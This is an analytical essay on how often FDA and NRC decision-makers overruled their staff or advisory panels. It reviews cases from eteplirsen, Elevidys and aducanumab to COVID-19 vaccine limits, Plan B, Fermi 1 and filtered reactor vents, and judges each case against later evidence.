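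In 2025 the FDA held fewer advisory committee meetings and went against their votes more often. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year and found that the FDA had gone against the panel after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two drugs after unfavourable votes and rejected one after a favourable vote. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement at 16% for 2020 to 2024. At that rate, there would be about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements in seven decisions, so the 2025 figure is only weak evidence that the FDA had become more willing to overrule its panels. The two series can't be joined because Jefferies evidently counts a narrower set of meetings than Daval does, with five for 2020 where he has 18.

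The FDA held fewer meetings at least partly by choice. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the agency's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he was considering an end to meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a lot of work. He later appeared to soften this position, and he left the agency in November. An insider also told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer meeting in May.

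No panel considered an individual drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, the date the FDA had scheduled for sessions on two AstraZeneca cancer drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). Consultants told BioSpace that the causes included turnover among the agency's leaders and stricter limits on advisers with industry ties. One executive thought faster internal reviews often settled the question before anyone could organise a public meeting.

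The committees have since met slightly more often. Over the summer the committee on gene therapies met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national campaign to recruit voting members and consumer representatives for its committees. The full-year count for 2026 is not yet available.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

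Agreement in 88% of cases does not by itself show that the FDA and its panels are usually right. Suppose that each drug either deserves approval or does not, that the panel and the agency are equally good at judging which, and that their mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). To agree in 88% of cases, each would have to be right about 94% of the time.

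The mistakes of an advisory committee and the FDA are not independent, because both look at the same trials and the committee hears the FDA's analysis before it votes. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree every time, whether they were right about 94% of drugs or 60%.

Daval and colleagues list three explanations for the agreement between the FDA and its panels. The panels may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was already going to do, or the FDA may arrange the meeting to favour the decision it wants. The third suspicion is old. According to a history from the National Academies Press, a congressional subcommittee once told the FDA to stop "seeking recommendations from advisory committees on matters that have already been decided" and not to use panels to get around critical reviews by its own staff.

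A count alone cannot separate these explanations. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of FDA approvals and found only one designed to estimate how much the votes influence the agency. That study, by Lavertu and Weimer, covered 1997 to 2006 and found that drugs with a larger share of favorable votes were more likely to be approved, and were approved sooner, after adjusting for other features of the drug and its market. However, better drugs would win more votes and faster approvals even if the votes had no influence, and it is difficult to adjust for that completely.

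The rate of agreement also depends on which cases the FDA sends to its panels. Agreement would be close to 100%, and the meetings almost useless, if it sent only drugs with overwhelming evidence, but it would be lower if the FDA sent only the hardest cases, even if both sides were very good judges. The mix does seem to vary. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported at one point that panels had backed each of the last 12 products they reviewed (*FDA’s Advisory Committees Just Can’t Say “No”*), and at another that the cancer committee had gone more than two years without a favourable vote on a new drug (*US FDA’s ODAC*). Members' standards could also have shifted, but a change in which drugs the FDA sent them is at least as likely.

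Daval and colleagues recorded the panel's vote and the FDA's action, but not what the agency's reviewers had recommended. This also limits what their data can show about whether decision-makers or staff judge better, because the agency's leaders may have backed their own staff in decisions against the panel and overruled them in decisions that followed it.

To find out who was right, researchers would have to compare votes and decisions with later trials, safety warnings and withdrawals. No published study appears to do this for committee votes. None of the 15 studies in the review by Forrest and colleagues does, although the review excluded work that looked only at outcomes such as withdrawals and could have missed a study that does.

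The closest study is of disagreements among the FDA's own reviewers. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. At least one reviewer had disagreed about 42 of them, for instance over safety or which patients should take the drug. Of these disputed drugs, 38% later had a new warning, a safety announcement or a withdrawal, compared with 62% of the others.

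The doubters may still have been right. The disputed drugs were more likely to carry the FDA's most serious warning from the start (48% against 31%), and the researchers suggest that the disagreements led the agency to deal with problems in advance. If a reviewer's objection leads to a warning on the label, that warning may prevent the harm that would have shown the reviewer was right.

Of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 were later withdrawn, received a new serious warning or prompted a public announcement about a new risk, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. Researchers could match records like these to committee votes to see whether drugs that panels had opposed fared worse.

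Researchers probably could not learn much about whether the panels or the FDA were right by comparing the later safety records of the drugs in Daval's data. Only 20 drugs reached the market after an unfavourable vote that no later panel reversed, compared with 142 after a favourable one. Suppose that safety problems emerged in 32% of the drugs the panels supported and 50% of those they opposed. That difference would strongly support the panels if it were real, but with so few drugs it would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero. Safety records also would not measure whether the drugs worked, which is what many unfavourable votes were about, and they would leave out the 40 drugs that panels opposed and the FDA kept off the market.

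## Drug decisions taken over reviewers' objections and what later evidence showed

When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports. If a senior official overruled the reviewers, the file often contains both their objection and the official's reply. The file therefore includes the recommendation of the agency's own scientists, which counts of panel votes leave out. Some of these disputes are old enough that later trials have tested each side's predictions.

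Overrides that let a drug onto the market are easier to check than those that keep one off it or narrow the group who can get it, because wider use produces more evidence about a drug's effects. The FDA can also require the maker of an approved drug to run another trial.

### Two treatments for Duchenne

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles waste because they cannot make a protein called dystrophin, and most need a wheelchair by their early teens. In 2016 the American company Sarepta was seeking approval for eteplirsen, a drug that makes cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene and produce a shortened form of dystrophin. It could help only about 13% of boys with Duchenne. Its main trial had twelve participants, and the four who started on a placebo switched to the drug after 24 weeks.

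The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug that changes a surrogate, a laboratory measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. In a second study, 48 weeks of eteplirsen raised dystrophin from an average of 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. Ellis Unger, who ran the office reviewing the drug, thought this far too little to help anyone and called eteplirsen "a scientifically elegant placebo". An advisory committee had taken the same side, by 7 votes to 6.

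Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled Unger. She thought that even a small increase was reasonably likely to help boys who started with almost no dystrophin. Unger appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to her. According to the FDA's file on the appeal, Woodcock had also said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning it needed investors' money to keep developing drugs. That is a reason to accept weaker evidence, but it has no bearing on whether eteplirsen works. Still, most of the dispute was about a prediction, because Woodcock and Unger both accepted the 0.44% figure and disagreed about what it would do for patients.

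The best test of that prediction comes from two related drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, which act on other stretches of the same gene. Unger's office turned golodirsen down in August 2019, citing infections and possible kidney damage. Peter Stein, the head of the Office of New Drugs, reversed that decision four months later. In November 2025 Sarepta announced the results of a placebo-controlled trial of both drugs in 225 boys. After 96 weeks, the treated boys climbed four steps slightly faster than those on placebo, but chance could easily explain the difference.

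In earlier studies the two drugs had raised dystrophin by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, about three times as much as eteplirsen had. If the larger increase doesn't clearly help, the smaller one probably doesn't either. This is good but indirect evidence for Unger's view. Sarepta blamed disruption during the pandemic for the result, and a small benefit is still possible. The trial that the FDA required for eteplirsen itself compared different doses and ran years behind schedule.

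Sarepta's next Duchenne treatment, Elevidys, led to two more overrides. It is a single infusion of a virus that carries a gene for a miniature dystrophin into the muscles. In a trial of 41 boys, it did no better than a placebo on the main measure of movement after 48 weeks, although a subgroup of 16 boys aged four and five seemed to benefit. An advisory committee backed approval by 8 votes to 6, but FDA reviewers recommended against it. Peter Marks, who then ran the agency's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled the reviewers in June 2023 and approved the treatment for four- and five-year-olds.

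Results came out four months later from a larger trial, which compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. Scores on a 34-point scale of movement rose by 2.6 points with the treatment and 1.9 with the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The treated boys were somewhat quicker at getting up from the floor and walking ten metres, and Marks found these secondary results persuasive. His reviewers did not, because a trial that measures many outcomes will often produce a favourable result on at least one. In June 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers again, as well as two senior managers, Nicole Verdun and Lola Fashoyin-Aje. He extended approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk, whom the trial had not enrolled.

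In the first half of 2025, two teenagers who used wheelchairs died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. A third person died the same way after receiving an experimental Sarepta treatment that used the same type of virus to treat another muscle disease. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, then let it resume them for boys who could walk. In November the agency withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk and added its most serious warning to the label.

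The reviewers had objected mainly that nobody had shown the treatment to work, so these deaths do not in themselves prove them right. Both sides knew that the treatment could injure the liver. For patients who could not walk, there was little evidence of benefit beyond a laboratory measure to weigh against that risk, so the staff's position looks stronger for this group. It is still unclear who was right about younger boys. Sarepta has reported that treated boys were doing better after two years than a comparison group from outside the trial, but such groups can differ from the treated patients in ways that nobody has measured.

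### Aducanumab and the antibodies that followed

The approval of aducanumab also relied on a surrogate, and here the decision-makers' prediction was more accurate. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo in one trial and no less in the other.

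The clinical reviewers in the FDA's neuroscience office, led by Billy Dunn, believed the favourable trial and looked for reasons why the other had failed, but the agency's statisticians saw no good reason to discount it. In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of an advisory committee voted that the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other member was uncertain.

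In June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it judged that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow Alzheimer's disease. Officials had told the advisory committee that they were not relying on amyloid in this way, so its members never voted on this argument. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who had succeeded Woodcock as head of the drug centre, backed the approval. Sylva Collins, the head of the biostatistics office, wrote that the evidence did not justify approval of any kind.

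Later trials of similar antibodies tested whether removing amyloid slows the disease. In 2022 a trial of lecanemab in 1,795 people found that it slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, and donanemab also slowed decline in a trial the following year. Another antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two trials, but it had removed less amyloid than its developers expected. Together, these results suggest that removing a lot of amyloid slows the disease a little. The sceptics had reason to doubt this in 2021, because many earlier amyloid drugs had failed, but the officials who approved aducanumab appear to have been right on this point.

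The benefit is small, however. Lecanemab's was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice it. Around 40% of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had brain swelling or small bleeds on their scans, compared with about 10% on a placebo. People who accept all these numbers could still disagree about whether to approve such a drug.

It is still unclear whether aducanumab works. Medicare, the government's health insurance for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Lecanemab's success makes it more likely that Collins was wrong about aducanumab's effect. But she had objected to the evidence available at the time, which included a large trial that showed no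 benefit.

### Nine years of dispute over Plan B

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that contains levonorgestrel, a hormone also used in many birth-control pills. In December 2003 FDA advisers voted 23–4 to let pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and the agency's reviewers agreed. In May 2004 Steven Galson, the acting head of the drug centre, rejected the change and signed the rejection letter himself. He thought the company's study had too few young teenagers to show that they could use the drug safely without a doctor, since it included only 29 girls aged 14 to 16 and none younger.

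GAO reported in 2005 that the directors who would normally have signed the letter disagreed with it. It also found Galson's reasoning novel, because the agency had usually been willing to extrapolate from older teenagers to younger ones. In 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over, and in 2009 a court ordered it to include 17-year-olds.

Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius used an argument similar to Galson's when she overruled Commissioner Margaret Hamburg in 2011. She pointed out that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by age 11 and that the company had no data on girls that young. In April 2013, federal judge Edward Korman ordered the FDA to remove the age limit and described Sebelius's decision as politically motivated. The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA then approved a one-pill version of Plan B for sale without age limits.

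The staff had predicted that teenagers could use the pill safely on their own, while many opponents feared that easy access would encourage risky sex. In randomised trials, women and teenagers who were given a supply of the pills in advance took emergency contraception more often, but did not have more unprotected sex or sexually transmitted infections. Nationally, the share of high-school students who had ever had sex fell from 47% in 2013 to 30% in 2021. That trend began before the age limit ended, so it isn't evidence that ending the limit did any good, but it is hard to reconcile with the opponents' fears.

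Women with an advance supply of the pill became pregnant about as often as other women, although some supporters had expected easier access to reduce unintended pregnancies. Sebelius's specific worry about 11-year-olds may never be properly tested, because so few of them are likely to buy the pill. On the larger question of whether teenagers would come to harm, the evidence favours the staff.

### The 2025 limits on COVID-19 vaccines

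On 1 April 2025 a committee of FDA reviewers recommended approving Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over (Wolfgang, 2025, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*). The same day, the acting head of the vaccine centre and another official asked the staff to pause the approval (FDA, 2025, *Addendum to the Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*). Peter Marks, the centre's previous head, had just left the agency after clashing with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On 17 April the centre asked Novavax for a further trial. Vinay Prasad signed the override but did not begin it, as he took over the centre only in May.

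On 16 May Prasad approved the vaccine only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that puts them at high risk. In his five-page *Center Director Decisional Memo* (Prasad, 2025), he argued that the risk of dying from an infection had fallen about tenfold since the Omicron variants appeared and immunity became widespread. He noted that it was already below 0.007% in 2022 for people under 73 with no other illness. He concluded that even rare side effects, such as myocarditis (inflammation of the heart), were now more likely to outweigh the benefit for people at low risk. He also distrusted observational studies, which compare people who chose to be vaccinated with people who did not, because those who seek out vaccines tend to be healthier and more careful.

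Two weeks later Prasad did the same to mNEXSPIKE, a new Moderna vaccine. The review committee had recommended approval (Kulinski, 2025, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*), and Moderna had asked for it to cover everyone aged 12 and over who had already had a COVID-19 vaccine. Prasad (2025), in *Center Director Override Memo*, objected that the main trial compared the new vaccine with Moderna's older one, whose current effectiveness was itself unknown. He also objected that only 5,706 people in the largest trial had received the new vaccine, too few to rule out uncommon harms. He was right about the trial's size. If myocarditis were as common as the 1.3 to 3.1 cases per 100,000 doses in male adolescents reported in *Updated Evidence for Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Vaccines for 2025-2026*, a trial that size would most likely have no cases.

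In July he overruled reviewers a third time and limited Moderna's older vaccine, Spikevax, to children aged 6 months to 11 years at increased risk, as BioPharma Dive reported.

The staff had looked at the same decline in severe disease and still concluded that the vaccines' benefits outweighed the risk of rare side effects, according to *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Marshall Independent. The report also quotes the official estimate that the virus had killed 32,000 to 51,000 Americans since the previous autumn. The health department defended Prasad's judgement as "rooted in gold standard science", according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*. He also had some support outside the administration. In both memos he quotes Califf, by then a former commissioner, who thought it reasonable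 to run placebo-controlled trials of boosters in people who are not at high risk.

In these memos, Prasad and the staff disagreed about how much a dose still helps a healthy person and about the standard of proof. Prasad wanted randomised trials before approving the vaccines for healthy people, whereas the staff were willing to rely on earlier trials, antibody levels and observational studies. Later observational evidence is therefore unlikely to persuade both sides.

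That evidence mostly favours the staff. In the 2024–25 season, a dose was 76% effective at preventing emergency department and urgent care visits for COVID-19 in children aged 9 months to 4 years, and 56% effective at ages 5 to 17, according to Fierce Pharma's *New CDC report backs COVID vaccine effectiveness in children*. Scientific American reported on research in which the vaccines also protected people without risk factors, though they worked best in older and sicker people. For 2025–26, Pharmacy Times (2026) reports 55% effectiveness against hospitalisation among all adults. The override most affected children and adults aged 18 to 64, but according to Drug Topics (2026), researchers studying that season could not produce separate estimates for either group, partly because so few had been vaccinated or hospitalised.

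Even a vaccine that is 50% effective may do little for someone at very low risk. If the chance of dying from an infection is 7 in 100,000, the upper limit Prasad gave, and a dose halves it for a season, the dose would prevent at most 3.5 deaths for every 100,000 people who caught the virus. It would prevent fewer among teenagers, whose risk is far lower. Deaths prevented are not directly comparable with cases of myocarditis after vaccination, which are usually mild, and death is not the only outcome worth preventing. Because both the benefit and the harm are small, it is hard to say which is greater for a healthy 20-year-old.

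As a solution, Prasad proposed a placebo-controlled trial in healthy people aged 50 to 64. Novavax and Moderna agreed to run such trials, and Pfizer started one. By April 2026 Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had decided to stop theirs, which had aimed for 25,000 to 30,000 participants, because too few people enrolled (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Moderna was also struggling to recruit, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer, BioNTech Halt Large US COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Over Slow Enrollment*. A completed trial of that size could have shown whether the vaccine prevented illness, but not whether it prevented deaths. At a risk of 7 deaths per 100,000 infections, a placebo group of 15,000 would have about one death even if everyone in it caught the virus.

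The officials who set the limits also restricted some evidence that might have counted against those limits. In October 2025 the FDA told its own scientists to withdraw two studies supporting the safety of COVID-19 vaccines that medical journals had accepted, according to ASCP's *FDA Officials Block Publication Of Studies Supporting Safety Of COVID-19, Shingles Vaccines* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. The scientists had analysed millions of patient records and found serious side effects to be very rare. In May 2026 the agency released an internal memo on vaccine safety. BioCentury, a trade publication, judged in *Dueling memos are a case study in the politicization of scientific data* (2026) that Prasad and other leaders had exaggerated a safety signal that was real but modest.

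This undermines Prasad's account of the harms more than his account of the benefits. It is still unclear whether another dose does healthy younger people more good than harm, and the trial that might have answered the question is now less likely to happen.

Marks, who headed the vaccine centre before Prasad, also overruled its staff on COVID-19 boosters. According to CBS News, he approved boosters during the pandemic despite the doubts of two senior career officials, who then left. Marty Makary often criticised him for this as FDA commissioner. One of the two officials, Phil Krause, later criticised Makary and his aides for eroding the agency's credibility.

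### Moderna's flu vaccine

In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine because the trial had compared it with a standard-dose flu shot in older people. The trial enrolled 40,805 adults aged 50 and over. Those who received the new vaccine had 26.6% fewer confirmed flu cases, and those aged 65 and over had 27.4% fewer, according to an opinion piece by the Stanford physician Jake Scott, published by CIDRAP. Prasad's letter cited no safety or effectiveness problems.

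The company's second trial found higher antibody levels after the new vaccine than after a high-dose shot. Antibody levels are only a surrogate for protection, but published results allow a rough, indirect comparison of flu cases. In the trial that led to its approval, the high-dose shot Fluzone had 24.2% fewer cases than the standard dose in people aged 65 and over. With the standard dose as the common baseline, Moderna's vaccine would lead to about 4% fewer cases than high-dose Fluzone (0.726/0.758). The two trials took place in different years, with different strains, so the true difference could easily be zero or favor Fluzone.

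In August, after Prasad had left, the FDA approved the vaccine, the first mRNA shot for seasonal flu, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026). The agency had evidently come to regard the trial as usable. But officials were again judging mostly the same data, so the approval is little evidence of how the vaccine compares with the high-dose shot. Moderna's study this winter should provide better evidence.

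Refusing to review the application was stricter than narrowing the label would have been. If the agency was concerned about older people, it could have reviewed the data for those aged 50 to 64, for whom the standard shot was an ordinary choice. It had also accepted the standard-dose comparison in advance, so the override seems hard to defend on procedural grounds, whatever the high-dose comparison eventually shows.

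### An objection nobody wrote down

In April 2026 Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug centre, blocked approval of Tzield, an infusion from Sanofi that slows the loss of insulin production in people who have just developed type 1 diabetes. An FDA memo from June describes the dispute. Every reviewer supported accelerated approval. The drug had preserved C-peptide, a by-product of making insulin, in patients aged 8 to 17, and a trial to confirm the benefit was already under way. Høeg thought the risks were too great. They included diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), cancer and reactivation of the Epstein–Barr virus.

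Høeg objected at three meetings of a council of senior officials, and on 9 April she told the reviewers she could not approve Tzield. The FDA then missed its deadline so that it could put the question to an advisory committee. Høeg never wrote a review of the safety evidence. After she left, her successor, Mike Davis, found consultations from four specialist groups, including one on cancer risk that she had requested, but no response from her. He sided with the staff and cancelled the committee meeting. The FDA approved the drug on 12 June.

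The staff had acknowledged the risks. The virus specialists recommended the FDA's most serious type of warning for Epstein–Barr reactivation. The cancer consultation reviewed five cases and concluded that there was no way to tell whether the drug had directly caused them. Nobody can judge yet whether Høeg was right, because the long-term safety studies are still running. If they find more cancers, it will be impossible to tell how likely she had thought this was.

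Other decisions have changed along with the leadership. According to a STAT report cited by RAPS, the FDA withdrew its objection to uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease after the departure of Makary and Prasad, who had both considered the data insufficient. BioCentury's *Tzield approval another sign Makary era over* (2026) presents the Tzield decision as part of the same change. The new officials' agreement with the staff is weak evidence that the staff were right, because officials replacing unpopular predecessors had other reasons to side with the staff.

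### Rosiglitazone, where the staff disagreed with each other

Staff disagreed about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, so officials had no single staff view to override. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined the results of 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The estimate was based on only 158 heart attacks, 86 among patients taking the drug and 72 in a somewhat smaller comparison group.

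David Graham, a drug safety reviewer at the FDA, wanted the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) off the market. Another reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through the files of RECORD, GlaxoSmithKline's own trial of about 4,400 patients, and believed that it had missed heart problems among those taking the drug. Other reviewers thought the case against the drug was weak. A panel of 33 advisers was also divided in July 2010. Twelve voted to withdraw the drug, ten to restrict it, and most of the rest for milder steps or none.

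In September Woodcock restricted rosiglitazone, so that in practice new patients could take it only if other drugs had not controlled their diabetes. Her decision was stricter than some of her staff wanted but less strict than Graham and others had advised. European regulators suspended the drug.

The FDA also required GlaxoSmithKline to have independent researchers re-examine RECORD. A team at Duke University reviewed the patients' records and judged again which of them had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of heart disease. It found no higher rate of these events among those taking rosiglitazone, and in November 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. The re-examination could not fix some of RECORD's flaws, notably that patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug.

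In 2020 a team led by Joshua Wallach at Yale reanalysed patient-level data from company trials and found that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a combined set of heart problems and deaths by about a third, largely because of heart failure, a danger doctors already knew about. For heart attacks alone, the estimate was a 17% increase, with a margin of error that included no increase. The available evidence probably favoured Graham in 2010 and his opponents in 2013. The 2020 analysis supports a position between theirs, roughly where Woodcock's decision had been.

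### Overrides under the present leadership

The officials behind the 2025 and 2026 overrides have all left their posts. Prasad departed in April 2026, and Makary resigned the next month. Høeg lost her post as head of the drug centre on 15 May, according to Fortune (2026). Kyle Diamantas then ran the agency temporarily. In November, the White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for the permanent job.

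On 30 November Kennedy named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, and some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term. Brenner used to work in the FDA's medical device division, and Kennedy said that she "brings the respect of career staff" (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). PBS News' *RFK Jr. names ally and MAHA supporter Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) describes her as an ally of Kennedy and a supporter of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement.

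In early December the New York Times reported that Trump and Kennedy had been overruling FDA scientists on product safety. In *Quelle surprise! Trump and RFK Jr. are overruling FDA scientists*, Gorski (2026) takes the report as confirmation that Kennedy wants a weaker FDA for everything except vaccines. Gorski, a surgeon, has criticised Kennedy for years, so his summary is partisan. If he is right about the pattern, recent overrides have been stricter than the staff's advice on vaccines and looser on other products. An official who applied a consistent standard of evidence would be more likely to depart from staff in the same direction each time.

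### A verdict for each case

All of these disputes left a public record of what officials and their staff believed, and most became well known because something went wrong or someone suspected political motives. Such cases are more likely to show that the staff were right, since few people re-examine an override that went well.

These cases are also a tiny fraction of the FDA's work. Califf has said that career civil servants make 99.95% of its decisions about individual products. He surely didn't mean the figure literally, but overrides are certainly rare. Several of the cases are also related, since two involve the same company and disease, and Prasad was responsible for two others. Counting the verdicts for each side therefore doesn't show how often staff are right when officials overrule them, and half of the disputes are too recent or too poorly tested to count for either side.

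| Case | Direction of the override | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Looser | Two sister drugs raised dystrophin more but did not clearly beat a placebo | Staff borne out so far |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Looser; staff split | Similar antibodies slowed decline slightly; Biogen ended the confirming trial | Undecidable for this drug; decision-maker borne out on amyloid |
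| Elevidys, 2023–24 | Looser | Larger trial missed its main goal; two teenagers who could not walk died | Staff borne out for patients who cannot walk; undecidable for others |
| Plan B, 2004 and 2011 | Stricter | No sign that easier access led to riskier sex | Staff borne out |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2025 | Stricter | Observational studies favour the vaccines; Pfizer's trial in healthy people stopped early | Undecidable so far |
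| Moderna's flu vaccine, 2026 | Stricter | FDA approved it six months later; high-dose comparison under way | Undecidable so far |
| Tzield, 2026 | Stricter | Høeg's successor approved it; safety studies continue | Undecidable so far |
| Rosiglitazone, 2010 | Between two staff views | Heart attack risk looks smaller than it did in 2007 | Undecidable |

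## Commissions that rejected staff proposals on reactors, search engines and money funds

An override is often easier to trace at a commission than at the FDA, but its result is harder to judge. A Duchenne drug can be tested in a trial with hundreds of boys, but a safety rule may concern an accident that nobody expects within a century, and when a commission declines to sue, no court decides the case.

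### A breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by the utility Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, for permission to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The reactor, Fermi 1, was to be a fast breeder, a type that makes new fuel while it runs, with liquid sodium as its coolant. Two months earlier a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test, and nobody could yet fully explain why its power had risen so fast.

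The AEC sent the plans to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside scientists and engineers. In June the committee replied that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. One fear was that melted fuel might collapse into a compact mass and start a second, more violent chain reaction. The commission kept the report confidential, but Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about it. The AEC granted a construction permit in August over Murray's objections.

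The conditional permit let the company build at its own financial risk, but required it to show that the reactor was safe before running it. The commissioners were therefore betting that research would answer the committee's questions in time, not claiming to know that the committee was wrong. Research did largely answer the questions about the Idaho accident. Later experiments traced the rise in power to fuel rods that bowed as they heated, and Fermi 1's design held its rods more firmly. The AEC let the reactor start up at low power in 1963.

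On 5 October 1966, operators raising the power noticed erratic readings, and then radiation alarms sounded in the containment building. They shut the reactor down by hand. Two of its 105 fuel assemblies had partly melted. Nobody was hurt, and no significant amount of radioactive material escaped. Engineers needed more than a year to find the cause, a piece of zirconium sheet that had come loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium. The designers had added the sheets late, by some accounts at the committee's urging, as a safety measure to help spread out any molten fuel.

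The accident is weak evidence that the committee was right, though critics of nuclear power have often cited it as proof. The committee had said that it lacked the information to rule out harm to the public, and the public came to no harm. The melted fuel did not start a second chain reaction, and the cause was a loose part that had nothing to do with the Idaho accident. But when a committee says it doesn't know enough about a machine, it is warning partly about faults that nobody has thought of, and this was one. Suppose the committee would have put the chance of some fuel melting at 20% and the commissioners at 10%. The accident then favours the committee's view by 2 to 1, and the lack of any injury slightly reduces that ratio.

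The dispute led Congress in 1957 to require the committee to review every power reactor and publish its reports, so outsiders could see its advice the next time a commission faced a similar choice.

### Filters on 31 reactors

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan raised doubts about 31 American reactors with similar designs, known as Mark I and Mark II. Their containment structures are small, so in a severe accident operators may have to vent steam and hydrogen to keep the pressure from rupturing them. If the fuel has already melted, radioactive material escapes with the steam. A filter on the vent would trap most of the radioactive material.

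In March 2012 the NRC ordered these plants to install reliable vents. In November the staff told the commissioners they could leave the order alone, require vents that would still work after the fuel had melted, require filters as well, or set a target for reducing releases and let each plant decide how to meet it. The staff recommended requiring both the stronger vents and the filters.

The staff recommended filters even though they acknowledged that the measurable costs outweighed the measurable benefits. According to a New York Times report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013), they argued that the estimates of risk were too uncertain to settle the matter. They also gave weight to defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent barriers in case one fails. They thought a further barrier especially worthwhile for Mark I and II containments,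 which are relatively likely to fail once the fuel melts.

The experts disagreed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had doubted Fermi 1, agreed with the staff that plants needed to reduce releases but recommended Option 4, as the NRC staff's reply to the committee shows. The industry also preferred Option 4. At the NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013) in January, Maria Korsnick, an executive at a company that ran several reactors, argued that cooling the molten fuel mattered more than filtering the vent. Uncooled fuel melts through the containment wall, and the release then bypasses the filter. Preston Swafford of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owned three Mark I reactors, was undecided and had set aside space for a filter building in case the analysis favoured one.

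On 19 March 2013 the commissioners chose Option 2. They also told the staff to spend a year on the technical case for a rule on filtering, with a final rule due by March 2017.

News reports and a campaign group disagreed about the vote count. Daly (2013), in *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents*, used the commission's records to report a 3–2 vote against requiring filters, with Chairman Allison Macfarlane and George Apostolakis in the minority. National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013) gave the same count. Beyond Nuclear, the campaign group, cited the same voting record in its press release *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation for filtered vent* (2013) but counted 4–1. It said that only Macfarlane voted to order the filters, that Apostolakis, William Magwood and William Ostendorff wanted to pursue filtering through the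 slower process of writing a rule, and that Kristine Svinicki opposed the order.

The counts seem to measure different things. The staff had asked for an immediate order, and the vote on that proposal is probably better described as 4–1. The other tally could still include Apostolakis as a supporter of filters because he favoured them by a different route. The two accounts disagree more seriously about Magwood and Ostendorff. Beyond Nuclear puts them on the same side as Apostolakis, while the Associated Press puts them on the opposite side. On either count, a majority rejected the staff's recommendation, and most of that majority put off the decision on filters without ruling them out.

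### Why the staff changed their minds

In December 2014 the NRC staff told the public that a rule on filters was "not necessary", according to Beyond Nuclear's *Federal Nuclear Regulator Opts Not To Reconsider Critical Safety Enhancements* (2014). The NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015), a staff paper from the following June, explains the staff's change of position.

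The estimates of how a release would affect people living nearby had hardly changed. In both analyses, nobody died of radiation sickness, and the added risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal, which is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. According to the new paper, the goal would be met even if nobody evacuated.

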